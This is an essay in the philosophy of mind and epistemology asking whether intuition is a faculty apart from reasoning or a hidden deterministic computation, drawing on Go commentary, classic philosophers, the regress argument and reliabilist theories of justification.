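# Is intuition opposed to rationality, or a deterministic process with hidden state?

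## The question and the terms it turns on

Intuition is a judgement, or a sense that something is true, that arrives without conscious reasoning. For example, a nurse feels that an infant is seriously ill before any test has come back, or a chess player sees at once that a move is good, and neither can say how they know. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about where such judgements come from. Some hold the separate-faculty view, that intuition is a source of judgement distinct from reasoning, whether superior to it, inferior to it or opposed to it. Others hold the hidden-computation view, that intuition is a computation whose intermediate steps are inaccessible to consciousness.

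Michael Redmond, an American professional player of the board game Go, has held something like each view in turn. In March 2016, while commentating on the third game between the Korean champion Lee Sedol and Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, he said that when he was young he had taken intuition for "god-given inspiration that came out of nowhere". *Michael Redmond on Intuition*, a transcript of the remark, records that he had since come to see it as memory or experience that a player has but cannot define, a "half-memory". In his account, a feeling about a position comes more or less automatically, and the player cannot explain the pattern recognition behind it because he does not consciously remember all the variations he has studied and played over the decades.

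Redmond certainly had the experience. In Go Magic's interview *The Best Move on the Board*, he recalls that an older player made him work through the classical collections of life-and-death problems (puzzles about whether a group of stones can survive) and told him he would need about three passes to turn professional. He later reached 9 dan, the highest rank. But he could not observe how his half-memory worked any more than other people can, so his remark is rather weak evidence for the hidden-computation view, though it states that view clearly.

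The disagreement continues. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) contends that human intuition allows insights that AI systems cannot have. *Bongard* (2026) presents a model built for "machine intuition", meaning the ability to learn relationships within situations and to judge directly from them. Given some evidence and a question, the model returns a probability for each possible answer and writes no explanation. It is hard to say how far the two papers contradict each other, because the first is about a person's trained sense of what matters in a situation and the second is about a way of producing answers. *Pathfinding* (Kotler, Mannino and colleagues, 2025), a review of the neuroscience, cites an earlier survey that found at least twenty definitions of intuition.

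### A state, a process and a faculty

Giving separate names to the mental state, the process that produces it and the supposed faculty clears up some of the confusion. Redmond's feeling that a group of stones is in trouble is a state that occurs at a particular moment and that he is aware of. (Even here, "intuition" can mean either having the feeling or the thing felt. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux (2009), in *Intuitions Are Inclinations to Believe*, borrow the terms "intuiting" and "intuited" for these.) The process is whatever happened in him between seeing the board and having the feeling. A faculty would be a standing power of the mind, like eyesight, that specifically produces intuitions.

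The psychologists Osbeck and Held, in *Rational Intuition*, conclude that the many philosophical uses of "intuition" share the idea of "an intellectual faculty of direct apprehension". "Direct" here means that the mind grasps something without inference or any other intervening thought. This is a stronger claim than that the apprehension feels direct, because a judgement can feel immediate even after a lot of mental processing. On the hidden-computation view, this is what normally happens.

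The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuition* (2012) points out that if intuitions have causes, some process produces them, and we can call that process a faculty. The label is harmless unless someone takes it to imply more, for example that intuition delivers truths in the way that vision delivers shapes and colours. So neither the existence of intuitions nor the discovery of a process behind them supports the separate-faculty view. Its defenders need to show that the process differs in kind from reasoning.

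### What kind of state an intuition is

Philosophers have mostly argued about the state, and their definitions fall into three families. Many psychologists, and philosophers sympathetic to them, take an intuition to be a belief formed without conscious inference from another belief. This definition adds no new kind of mental state, since everyone already accepts that there are beliefs. But an intuition can persist after the person gives up the belief. The naive comprehension axiom of set theory holds that for any condition there is a set containing exactly the things that meet it. This looks obvious but is false, because the set of all things that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. The philosopher George Bealer, in his half of Bealer and Strawson's *The Incoherence of Empiricism*, reports that the axiom still seems true to him, although he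 knows about the paradoxes and does not believe it. He compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length still look unequal after one has measured them.

Another family of accounts treats an intuition as a disposition to believe a proposition, which someone can have without accepting the proposition. This allows for Bealer's case, but many dispositions to believe are not intuitions. Someone standing near a dog she hasn't noticed is disposed to believe that a dog is nearby, since she would believe it if she turned her head, but she has no intuition that one is there. Ernest Sosa therefore counts only a disposition that comes merely from understanding the proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to this version too. Someone driving home in heavy traffic may be disposed to accept the comprehension axiom merely because she understands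 it, but while her mind is on the road she is having no intuition about sets.

Bealer belongs to the remaining family, which treats an intuition as a distinct kind of seeming, a conscious state in which a proposition seems true to someone whether or not they believe it. His example is one of de Morgan's laws (for instance, if P or Q is true, then P and Q are not both false). At first the law may seem neither true nor false, but after a moment's thought it suddenly just seems true. Lines on a page can also seem unequal, so this family has to count only intellectual seemings as intuitions, not sensory ones. It doesn't need to posit a special faculty, and in *A Theory of the A Priori*, Bealer (1999) denies that he means a magical power or a mysterious faculty.

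Timothy Williamson uses mountains as a counterexample to the seeming account. Some metaphysical theories imply that there are no mountains, and philosophers call this highly counterintuitive. But people know that there are mountains by looking, not through an intellectual seeming. Defenders of the account can answer that the counterintuitive claim is that no arrangement of matter could ever amount to a mountain, or that "counterintuitive" here only means "contrary to something very well supported".

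Williamson also doubts that the special seemings exist. When he considers the comprehension axiom, he finds only an inclination to believe it, which he resists because he knows better. In *What Intuitions Are Like*, Chudnoff (2011) replies on Bealer's behalf with a dilemma. Suppose Bealer has the same inclination and has overlooked it. If it is unconscious, it cannot be his intuition, which is conscious. If it is conscious, someone has to explain how he missed it. Earlenbaugh and Molyneux think inclinations combine as forces do, so a pull towards the axiom can persist while knowledge of the paradox outweighs it. Chudnoff puts the same dilemma to them. He knows what it is like to feel pulled both ways about a political forecast, and he feels nothing like that about sets.

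The argument now depends on introspection by a few philosophers, who report different things. The choice between the two main views does not depend on settling their disagreement, because all three families of definitions describe the finished state and leave open what produces it. Even the belief definition rules out only conscious inference as its source.

The breadth of the definition matters more. Bealer excludes hunches from intuition. In *The Incoherence of Empiricism* he imagines someone with a hunch that a coin is in his left hand. The hunch vanishes when he opens his right hand and sees the coin, whereas the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to a person who has measured them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise sets aside the expert judgements of nurses, firefighters and chess players as different in kind from philosophical intuitions. In this narrow sense, Redmond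 was not talking about intuition. The broad sense, any judgement or sense of truth that arrives without conscious reasoning, covers both the Go player and the logician, but a finding about one of them may not hold for the other.

### Algorithms and neural networks

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions that lead from an input to an output. A person or a machine can carry out each instruction without judgement. To multiply 17 by 24 on paper, one multiplies 17 by 20 to get 340, multiplies 17 by 4 to get 68, and adds the two to get 408. A child can do this correctly without knowing why it works. Computing, in the ordinary sense, means carrying out an algorithm. According to the hidden-computation view, brains do this when an intuition forms.

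A neural network is a program that computes with many adjustable numbers, called weights, whose values come from training. Its basic unit takes in numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to get w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. It passes on this sum or, in a common design, passes on zero if the sum is negative. The units are arranged in layers. Each layer feeds the next, and the last gives an output, such as a score for every possible move in a Go position. During training, a procedure compares the output with the desired one, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples. Running the finished network is still an algorithm, a long series of multiplications and additions, even though no programmer wrote down what makes a move good.

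AlphaGo combined networks of this sort with a search through possible continuations. Fortune (2016) reported that Google's executives said Go has too many possible moves for brute calculation, and that the program approximated human intuition by training on old matches and simulated games. Lee opened the first game unusually, and Redmond suspected that Lee was trying to take the computer outside its database. After talking to the programmers, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that there was no such database. The program recognised patterns it had learned, so it did not need an exact match. Redmond described himself in similar terms the next day, though similar descriptions do not establish that two systems work alike inside.

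### Three claims in one view

The hidden-computation view makes three claims that each need separate evidence: intuition is computed, the computation is deterministic, and its steps are inaccessible to consciousness.

*Intuition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses everyday examples to argue that intuition is computation. When a person catches a thrown ball, the post argues, her brain must have done something that approximates Newtonian physics without her being aware of it. The answer to 8 × 5 also just appears. In the post's words, "The algorithms are hidden." The catch is good evidence that some process used information about the ball's flight, but it is much poorer evidence about which process, because the hand's final position doesn't show what steps brought it there.

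A process is deterministic if it has exactly one possible output for each combination of input and internal state. Redmond could judge the same position differently on Monday and Friday and still be deterministic, if something inside him, such as his memory or tiredness, had changed in between. Internal variables like these are a system's hidden state: they help determine its output, but they aren't visible to an outsider or available to the system's own reporting. A machine that uses a truly random source at some step still computes but isn't deterministic, and the same might be true of a brain. Redmond's account of half-memory provides no evidence either way.

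The claim about consciousness is about conscious access, the ability to notice a mental process or state and report it. People have conscious access to an intuition but not to the steps that produce it. Kotler and colleagues describe a sense of having gathered facts and made a decision, while the actual process "remains hidden from view, both objectively and subjectively". The claim covers only the subjective part. Even if neuroscientists could one day read every step from a brain scan, the person being scanned would still lack conscious access to those steps.

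A process can have some of these properties without the others. Multiplication on paper is a deterministic computation with every step in view. Digestion is entirely hidden from consciousness, but few people would call it a computation. The claim about access is also compatible with the separate-faculty view, at least in the versions that take "direct apprehension" literally, where people cannot report the steps because there were none. We should therefore expect the expert to be unable to say how she knew on either view, so her silence cannot decide between them.

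### Fast, slow and rational

Psychologists often call intuition System 1 and explicit reasoning (thinking in steps that the thinker is aware of and can state) System 2. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman took these labels from Keith Stanovich and Richard West and popularized them in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In his definitions, quoted on the website Farnam Street, System 1 works automatically and quickly, with little effort and no sense of voluntary control, while System 2 gives attention to effortful mental work, "including complex computations". The introduction to *Of 2 Minds*, an excerpt from the book, illustrates the two with a pedestrian who reacts to a speeding taxi and a student who works through algebra with pencil and paper. The labels stand for kinds of thinking rather than parts of the brain, and some psychologists doubt that there are two kinds. Kahneman's "complex computations"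 are effortful ones, like long multiplication, so his definitions don't rule out computation in System 1.

Whether a person can see the steps of her thinking is a separate question from whether the result is rational, so System 2 should not be equated with rationality. Philosophers dispute the standards of rationality. On one rough standard, a judgement is rational if it rests on good grounds or comes from a reliable process, meaning that a large share of the judgements it produces are true in the environment where the person uses it. By this standard, a judgement can be rational or irrational whether or not the person can see the steps that led to it.

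| | Rational | Not rational |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden computation | An experienced nurse senses that a newborn has sepsis, and such feelings of hers usually prove right | An executive buys a carmaker's shares because he likes its cars, without noticing that he has answered an easier question |
| Computation with open steps | A pupil works out 17 × 24 on paper and gets 408 | An astrologer calculates a chart without a slip and predicts a wedding from it |

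The top row is based on the assumption that both feelings come from a computation, and the nurse's good record is also assumed for the example. The executive example comes from Kahneman. The astrologer example is adapted from Bealer's remark that using astrology charts as evidence is hardly enough to make them evidence. Anyone can inspect every step of her working, and her arithmetic may be perfect, but the chart has no bearing on the wedding.

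So intuition could be a deterministic process with hidden state and still be rational in some people but not others, or in one person only on some subjects. Yet people quite easily infer that a hidden process is irrational. According to *Diagnosing intuition* (2025), medical literature has mostly described intuition as an irrational feeling that clinicians may or may not trust. Clinicians' inability to explain the feeling is not enough reason to call it irrational. To judge that, one would have to know how often the feeling is right, and for which illnesses.

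## Intuition as a faculty apart from reasoning

The medical writers are suspicious of intuition, but Descartes thought it the most certain knowledge people have. In *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he left unfinished around 1628, he defines it as a conception that a clear and attentive mind forms so distinctly that no doubt remains. He says it comes from the "light of reason" alone and distinguishes it from the senses and the imagination. A nurse's feeling about an infant would not count as intuition in this sense. His examples are the knowledge that one exists and that a triangle has just three sides.

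Descartes also ranked intuition above deduction. Nobody can attend to every link of a long deduction at once, so the reasoner has to rely on memory, which can fail. Gaukroger explains in *Descartes's Conception of Inference* that Descartes modelled deduction on intuition, so that reasoning becomes more like intuition as it improves. Someone who has worked out how A relates to B, B to C and C to D should run through the links repeatedly until she can take in the whole chain almost at a glance.

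Spinoza illustrates intuition in the *Ethics* (Part II, Proposition 40) with the problem of taking three numbers and finding a fourth that is to the third as the second is to the first. Merchants multiply the second by the third and divide by the first, because a teacher told them to, because it worked on small numbers, or because they know Euclid's proof. But given 1, 2 and 3, everyone sees that the answer is 6. Spinoza placed this intuitive knowledge above reasoning from general principles. His example doesn't settle whether a person who sees the answer has skipped the multiplication or done it without noticing.

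Both philosophers contrasted intuition with reasoning in steps but regarded it as reason at its best, so neither opposed it to rationality. Henri Bergson, however, set intuition against the intellect. In *Introduction to Metaphysics* (1903) he argues that the intellect analyses a thing into features it shares with other things, whereas intuition enters into the thing and grasps what is unique to it. He says that photographs of a town from every possible angle would never add up to the town one walks about in. His main example was time, which people live through as a continuous flow but the intellect cuts into instants. Bergson's intuition has little to do with that of nurses or chess players. It takes long effort, and words cannot fully express what it grasps, so it is hard to see how anyone else could check it.

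In *Psychological Types* (1921), Carl Jung calls intuition an "irrational function", meaning that it is outside reason rather than contrary to it. He counts thinking and feeling as rational functions because both judge. Thinking sorts ideas into true and false, and feeling gives things a value. Sensation and intuition are irrational because they only register something. He compares them to brute facts that have no grounds in reason, such as the earth having a moon. He also describes intuition as perception by way of the unconscious, and a defender of the hidden-computation view could accept nearly all of this.

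### Seemings as evidence

George Bealer, Laurence BonJour, Michael Huemer and Elijah Chudnoff defend different forms of the current separate-faculty view, which is mainly about the conscious state of having an intuition and what that state can justify. A case by Edmund Gettier, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how philosophers use such states. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His belief is true and justified, but it seems not to be knowledge. Many philosophers treat this intuition as evidence against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief.

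Bealer restricts the relevant seemings to those that present a proposition as necessary, which excludes expectations about how a physical experiment would turn out. BonJour writes in *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998) that when he considers a simple inference carefully, he just sees that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. He calls this rational insight. Huemer holds that if something seems true to a person, she has some justification for believing it unless she has grounds for doubt. Chudnoff adds that in an intuition one seems to be aware of what makes the proposition true. For instance, someone who pictures two circles may seem to see why they cannot cross at more than two points.

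These accounts are compatible with seemings having causes, so they conflict with the hidden-computation view only if a further argument is added. The best such argument concerns where reasoning starts.

### The regress argument

1. Reasoning gives a person a justified conclusion only if she justifiably accepts the premises and the step from them to the conclusion.
2. If she could accept these only through further reasoning, she would need further premises and steps for that, and so on without end.
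3. Nobody can complete an endless series of inferences, yet people do have justified conclusions.
4. So people justifiably accept some premises and steps without inferring them from anything.
5. Only intuition could justify these.
6. So intuition cannot itself be an inference, even a hidden one.

The argument about premises is familiar. BonJour (1978) quotes a version by Anthony Quinton, who concludes that there must be some beliefs that do not owe their credibility to other beliefs. BonJour opposed such foundations at the time but admitted that the argument looked decisive.

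The steps need a separate argument, which Carroll gave in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He declines to accept (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other, because he has not accepted (C) that if A and B are true, Z must be true. He accepts C when Achilles asks him to, but then wants (D) that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. E follows in the same way, and so on. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing, and the tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps.

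Achilles mistakenly treats a rule of inference as another premise. At some point a reasoner has to draw a conclusion from the premises without first accepting another statement that permits it.

Peter Klein rejects the demand for starting points. He defends infinitism, the view that justification needs an endless supply of reasons and no foundations, and considers it the only workable alternative to scepticism. Infinitists do not require anyone to recite the whole series, only to have a further reason available whenever one is needed. But an infinitist still has to draw conclusions from her reasons, so she also faces the regress in Lewis Carroll's tortoise dialogue.

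The case for unargued steps is therefore strong, but it is much less clear that intuition justifies them. In his half of Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning*, Paul Boghossian argues against rational insight, seemingly the obvious candidate. In his example, he believes that if today is the 20th, Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall, and that today is the 20th. He concludes that she is playing today by modus ponens, the rule that lets him infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". Suppose he knows by insight that every inference of this form is valid. To apply this knowledge, he has to reason that all such inferences are valid, that this one has the right form, and that it is therefore valid. That reasoning also uses modus ponens, so he must already have the ability that the insight was meant to explain.

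If the insight is into this one inference, the thinker still has to reason from its validity, and from his being justified in believing the premises, to his being justified in believing the conclusion. Crispin Wright suggested how a defender of insight could avoid this further reasoning. Recognising that an inference is valid might justify the conclusion directly, as seeing the sky justifies believing that it is blue. Boghossian thinks the gap between recognising validity and being justified in the conclusion is too wide for that. He compares it to the step from seeing dark clouds to believing that it will rain, which needs an inference even when nobody spells it out.

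Boghossian also objects that no one has explained what the insight consists in. It can't work like perception, because the things we perceive cause our experiences, and a logical relation is abstract and causes nothing. BonJour suggests that when we think about triangles, triangularity is somehow present in the thought. Boghossian replies that triangularity would then be equally present in the thought that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees and in the thought that they add up to 320, so its presence can't explain why only the first is justified.

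Boghossian concludes that some inferences must be "blind but justifying", meaning that the reasoner makes them properly without knowing anything about their validity. *Reasoning without regress*, a review of more recent attempts to answer Carroll, also favours blind inference.

Romina Padro developed a related puzzle from unpublished work by Saul Kripke. Suppose someone believes that everything is extended in space, but has never inferred a claim about a particular thing from a claim about everything. We teach her the rule that whatever holds of everything holds of each thing. To conclude that a certain atom is extended, she would have to apply this general rule to the atom, which is the kind of step she has never made. Padro infers that nobody could adopt such a rule by learning it as a proposition. Our grasp of it may be a skill, or a habit produced by a mechanism that is not a state of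 knowledge.

Besson (2019), in *Knowledge of Logical Generality and the Possibility of Deductive Reasoning*, objects that Padro and Boghossian both misdescribe ordinary reasoning. Someone who infers "it is light" from "it is day" and "if it is day, it is light" need not be applying a general principle to a case, so the circularity may never arise. Her objection partly helps BonJour, since it leaves room for conscious knowledge of logic, but it doesn't show that only a seeming could justify the inference. The regress may end in a disposition to pass from one thought to another, and a hidden mechanism could well produce such a disposition.

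### Causes and justifications

A disposition explains why someone draws a conclusion, but she may still lack justification for drawing it. Boghossian imagines a person who learns that x, y, z and n are whole numbers, with n greater than 2, and immediately concludes that xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. For positive numbers this inference never fails, because Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but someone who knows nothing of the proof is not justified in making it.

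Boghossian proposes that a blind inference is blameless when a person must be willing to make it to have one of the concepts involved. Someone who never inferred by modus ponens would not have the concept "if". But some concepts require a willingness to make bad inferences. To have the concept behind the old slur "boche", a person must be willing to infer from someone's being German that he is boche, and from his being boche that he is cruel. Boghossian therefore limits the proposal to concepts that people can have without first accepting a disputable belief about the world.

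In *The Rationality of Deductive Inference*, Smithies also separates cause from justification. He asks whether Jerry Fodor's hypothesis that the mind computes in a "language of thought" explains what makes deduction rational or only what causes it. The last step of the regress argument confuses these two questions. In Boghossian (2014), inference means reasoning with beliefs. If an intuition were an inference in this sense, its justification would depend on further beliefs, and the regress would start again. But a process can compute something without reasoning from beliefs. When a woman sees a cup on the table, she doesn't infer its presence from beliefs about light and edges, although her visual system does a great deal of processing before she sees it. Like her belief that the cup is there, an intuition could be a starting point for justification and still be the end product of a long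 causal process.

The regress doesn't return even if some hidden processes draw on stored beliefs, as a defender might answer. The point is fair for experts. If Michael Redmond's sense of a Go position comes from games he half remembers, its credibility presumably depends on them. But the tortoise got stuck because he had to accept another statement before each step, and a mechanism doesn't accept statements. An engineer can build a circuit that goes from "P" and "if P, then Q" to "Q" in a few operations, without Carroll's C. So the regress argument supports the claim that reasoning has unreasoned starting points, but leaves open whether a computation produces them.

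### First principles and straight lines

The Israeli rabbi Michael Avraham, in *What Is Intuition?*, tries to rule out the computation more directly. He imagines Reuven, who works for years on a scientific problem, and Shimon, who hears the problem and immediately gives the same answer. Avraham allows that Shimon's brain may have gone through Reuven's steps rapidly and without awareness, in which case someone could write the calculation out. But he argues that nobody reaches first principles, such as the principle of causality, by any series of steps, fast or slow, so there is no calculation to write out. He holds that the intellect perceives them.

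Avraham's evidence is the way scientists generalise. When five measurements of force and acceleration lie on a straight line, infinitely many wavy curves also pass through the same points, but the scientist picks the line, and the next measurement often falls on it. Avraham argues that such predictions would almost always fail if the choice were arbitrary. He doesn't think past experience can explain their success either, because learning from experience already means picking one generalisation out of many.

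He recognises that neural networks are a problem for this argument. They generalise from examples to new cases by mechanical calculation, and it would be odd to credit them with intellectual perception. He answers that programmers put their own insights in, for example when they instruct a program to look for a straight line. A reader objects in the comments that a researcher who had never seen the sun could train a standard network to predict the growth of fruit from sunlight, and its predictions for new cases would still improve. The reader says the programmer has supplied at most something very general, like a preference for simple functions, and later cites work suggesting that training favours simple solutions partly because they take up more of the space of possible weights. Avraham replies that the structure of a network is itself information that does not come from experience, as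 is the structure of the brain.

This reply seems to concede too much. If a preference for simple laws can lie in the structure of a network, it can also lie in the structure of a brain shaped by evolution, and the brain could then produce first principles without perceiving them. An engineer could list every multiplication a network uses to arrive at the straight line, and the list would be a calculation behind the judgement but not an argument for it. Avraham may well be right that first principles cannot be derived from more basic premises, but a computation could still produce them. He can still ask why a built-in preference should fit the world so well. That is a good question about whether to trust the preference, but intellectual perception is only one possible answer.

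### Seemings as products of self-monitoring

Timothy Williamson reports that he finds in himself only an inclination to believe the comprehension axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a passage in which he reports the same about Gettier's case. If he is right about people in general, there are no special seemings that could justify beliefs.

Psychology offers an alternative to comparing introspective reports as a way to approach the dispute. Paget-Woods (2020), in *A New Theory of Intuition*, proposes that some philosophical seemings are what psychologists call epistemic feelings. The best-known example is the feeling of knowing, a person's sense that she can answer a question before the answer has come to mind. In studies modelled on game shows, contestants rely on this feeling when they press the buzzer. Paget-Woods is mainly interested in the feeling of rightness, which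 is the sense that a proposition is true or an argument is sound, and its opposite, the feeling of error.

On his account, when a person thinks about a proposition or works through an argument, another part of her mind monitors how the thinking goes, for instance how fluent (quick and easy) it is. This monitoring produces a feeling about the proposition itself, which inclines her to believe it or to think again. She is not aware of the monitoring, so the proposition simply seems true.

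Some of the evidence comes from experiments that vary fluency, or how easily people process information. Statements tend to seem true when their colour makes them easy to read against the background, and false when it makes them hard to read. When Christian Unkelbach gave participants feedback that associated fluency with falsehood, they learned to reverse these judgements. Valerie Thompson and Stephen Johnson gave people reasoning problems, some of which contained conflicting cues. People generally thought longer about the conflicting problems, but those whose feeling of rightness did not respond to the conflict did not. This suggests that the feeling itself affects how much people reflect.

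These feelings closely resemble Bealer's seemings. They arise involuntarily, can be mistaken, and often persist after the person has stopped believing what they incline her to believe. This would explain why the naive comprehension axiom still seems true to Bealer. They can also follow explicit reasoning. A sceptic argues that you don't know you are not a brain in a vat, that if you don't know this you don't know you have hands, and that therefore you don't know you have hands. The conclusion sounds absurd at first, and only someone who has worked through the argument feels inclined to believe it. Paget-Woods rejects the simpler theory that intuitions are just System 1 judgements because, although the feeling is automatic, the thinking that triggers it may be slow and deliberate.

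He identifies epistemic feelings with seemings because they share ten features, but two different states could share all ten. He also restricts his argument to the intuitions that philosophers cite for epistemic contextualism, the theory that the standards for "knowing" shift with the conversation, so extending it to all seemings would need more work.

Within these limits, the proposal reconciles the two sides about what a seeming is. A seeming is a conscious state distinct from belief, as Bealer holds, and a hidden computational mechanism could produce it. Williamson's inclination also has a place, since Paget-Woods holds that the feeling of rightness tempts people to believe. But he distinguishes the feeling from the temptation, because the feeling that a proposition is true can be correct or incorrect, whereas the temptation is towards an act of judging, and acts are neither true nor false.

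The reconciliation does not extend to the value of seemings as evidence. Chudnoff's geometer seems to see why the circles cannot cross a third time, but a feeling of rightness includes no apparent insight into why something is true. The feeling also depends on how the thinking went, which may have little to do with the facts. People tend to feel that even a plainly invalid argument is sound when they already believe its conclusion. Paget-Woods therefore suggests that seemings may primarily be evidence about our own thinking, and only indirectly about the proposition. A strong feeling of rightness could even be evidence against a proposition, if it was a sign of bias. BonJour could hardly accept this, because his rational insight is supposed to reveal that a conclusion must be true. If Paget-Woods is right, a feeling of rightness deserves trust only where thoughts that come easily are usually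 true, and people cannot learn whether they are from the feeling itself.

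## What it takes for a judgement to be rational

A feeling of rightness cannot show whether an intuition deserves trust, so anyone who calls an intuition rational needs some other reason. Philosophers and psychologists use at least four standards of rationality, and some of their disagreements about intuition come from applying different ones.

A judgement is rational by the standard of coherence if it fits the thinker's other beliefs. Someone who believes that all her keys are in the drawer and that her car key is in her coat fails this standard, wherever the key is. Degrees of confidence must also fit together, so it is incoherent to think rain and wind tomorrow more likely than rain. In *Irrationality*, Samuels and Stich (2015) describe a demanding version of this standard, which the philosopher Edward Stein calls the Standard Picture. On this view, a rational person reasons by principles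 based on logic, probability theory and decision theory (the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain).

Reliability, the standard that the experienced nurse met and the astrologer failed, concerns only how often a process gets things right.

A judgement is responsive to evidence if it would change if the relevant evidence changed. A doctor who suspects measles because of a rash is responsive if she would drop the idea on hearing that the child had fallen into nettles. A father who would think his son innocent whatever the police found is not responsive, even if the son is innocent.

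The standard of stated reasons requires a thinker to be able to give the reasons for her judgement. A conspiracy theorist may meet this standard, since his beliefs are coherent and he has an answer to every question, even though most of what he believes is false.

### The argument from unstated reasons

The suspicion that intuition is irrational usually comes from the standard of stated reasons. Written out, the argument is short:

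1. A judgement is rational only if the thinker can state reasons for it.
2. Someone who judges by intuition cannot state reasons for her judgement.
3. So no intuitive judgement is rational.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but only the demand for stated reasons rules out all intuitions in advance. If the standard were reliability, the argument would have to claim that intuitions never come from a reliable process, and a nurse whose feelings usually prove right is a counterexample. Some intuitions also cohere with what the person already believes, and some would change with the evidence, so the standards of reliability, coherence and responsiveness to evidence all require judging intuitions case by case.

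The second premise is too strong. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not describe how they did it. But when the researchers asked about particular incidents, the nurses identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A defender of the argument can answer that a judgement has to be rational when the person makes it, and that the nurses could give these reasons only later.

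That leaves the first premise, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman rejects in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He writes about justified belief rather than rational judgement, but the question is much the same. He observes that philosophers often think of a justification as an argument the believer could give if challenged. He requires only that something about how she came to hold the belief makes it justified. Someone who has forgotten the excellent evidence she once had for a belief could not defend it, but Goldman thinks she is still justified in holding it. He also thinks that animals and young children have justified beliefs, though they have no opinions about where those beliefs came from.

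The first premise would also make much of ordinary perception irrational. People recognise a friend's face at once but would struggle to list the features they recognised it by. People also soon run out of reasons to state. In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the tortoise keeps asking for a further premise to justify the same inference, and Achilles can never supply enough.

Asking for reasons is still useful, because other people can check reasons but not a feeling. A surgeon who proposes an operation therefore owes her patient more than "I just know". But this is a duty to explain her judgement to the patient, and the judgement may be rational before she has worked out the explanation.

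### Goldman's defence of reliability

Goldman observes that wishful thinking, confused reasoning, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce beliefs that people call unjustified and that are often false, while perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection produce beliefs that people call justified and that are mostly true. He concludes that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused it. Justification therefore comes in degrees. Someone who saw a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards is better justified in believing that she saw one than someone who glimpsed it far away, because beliefs from distant glimpses are more often wrong.

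Reasoning needs separate treatment, since good reasoning from false premises often leads to false conclusions. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. His theory then has two main clauses:

- If a process takes no beliefs as input, the beliefs it produces are justified if the process is reliable.
- If a process takes beliefs as input, the beliefs it produces are justified if the process is conditionally reliable and the input beliefs are themselves justified.

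Neither clause mentions conscious access. Goldman says explicitly that "intuiting" a simple logical truth happens too fast for introspection to take it apart, but that mental operations are going on all the same, as they are in calculating prodigies who cannot report their methods. (Whether such operations count as inference is a separate question.)

Goldman adds a condition to deal with people who ignore evidence they already have. In his example, Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at seven and that his memories of that year are invented. Jones continues to believe the memories, which are genuine. His memory is reliable, but he seems unjustified because he should have taken his parents' word into account. Goldman therefore requires that the person has no other reliable process available that would have led her to give up the belief. He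 mainly has in mind processes such as recalling evidence and thinking about what follows from it, since nobody can be expected to keep gathering new evidence for ever. With this condition, justification depends partly on how a person responds to evidence, as well as on whether the process that produced the belief is reliable.

It is harder to decide what counts as one process. A process defined as narrowly as this nurse's feeling about this baby on this night happens only once, so its success rate is either 0% or 100%. "Intuition" is too broad, because it covers both nurses and roulette players, and their average success rate doesn't show how reliable either group is. Goldman admits that he has no exact rule for choosing the right description. We therefore can't usefully ask whether intuition is reliable without specifying whose intuition, and about what.

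### The chicken sexer, Norman and Truetemp

Hatcheries employ people to separate male from female chicks on the day they hatch. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports that experts can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each chick's rear opening for less than half a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that sexers often claim to have no idea how they decide. *Thank God It’s Sexy Friday*, from The Last Word on Nothing, reprints a remark that one sexer passed on from a colleague: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

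Experts who could not explain their judgements were usually still responding to a real difference. Biederman and Shiffrar asked people with no experience to sex chicks from 18 pictures, and they improved significantly once they had detailed instructions about what to look for. So at least part of the relevant difference can be put into words, even if an expert who relies on it cannot do so.

BonJour invented a harder case in 1980. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York. The belief is true and was produced by his clairvoyance, but no image or sensation comes with it. BonJour considers Norman irrational because, as far as Norman can tell, he has no way of knowing where the President is.

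In a thought experiment by Keith Lehrer, a surgeon implants an accurate thermometer in Mr Truetemp's head without telling him, along with a tiny computer that makes him think of the correct temperature. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer. He correctly accepts that it is 104 degrees, but Lehrer says that Truetemp surely doesn't know this.

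| | Chicken sexer | Norman | Truetemp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Fits what she knows of her record | Contradicts no particular belief of his, but has no support from the others | As for Norman |
| Reliability | Yes | Yes, by stipulation | Yes, by stipulation |
| Responsiveness to evidence | Yes, she looks at the chick and has learned from practice | Doubtful, since he has no evidence to respond to | Doubtful, since he accepts the thoughts without checking |
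| Stated reasons | Often none for the particular chick | None | None |

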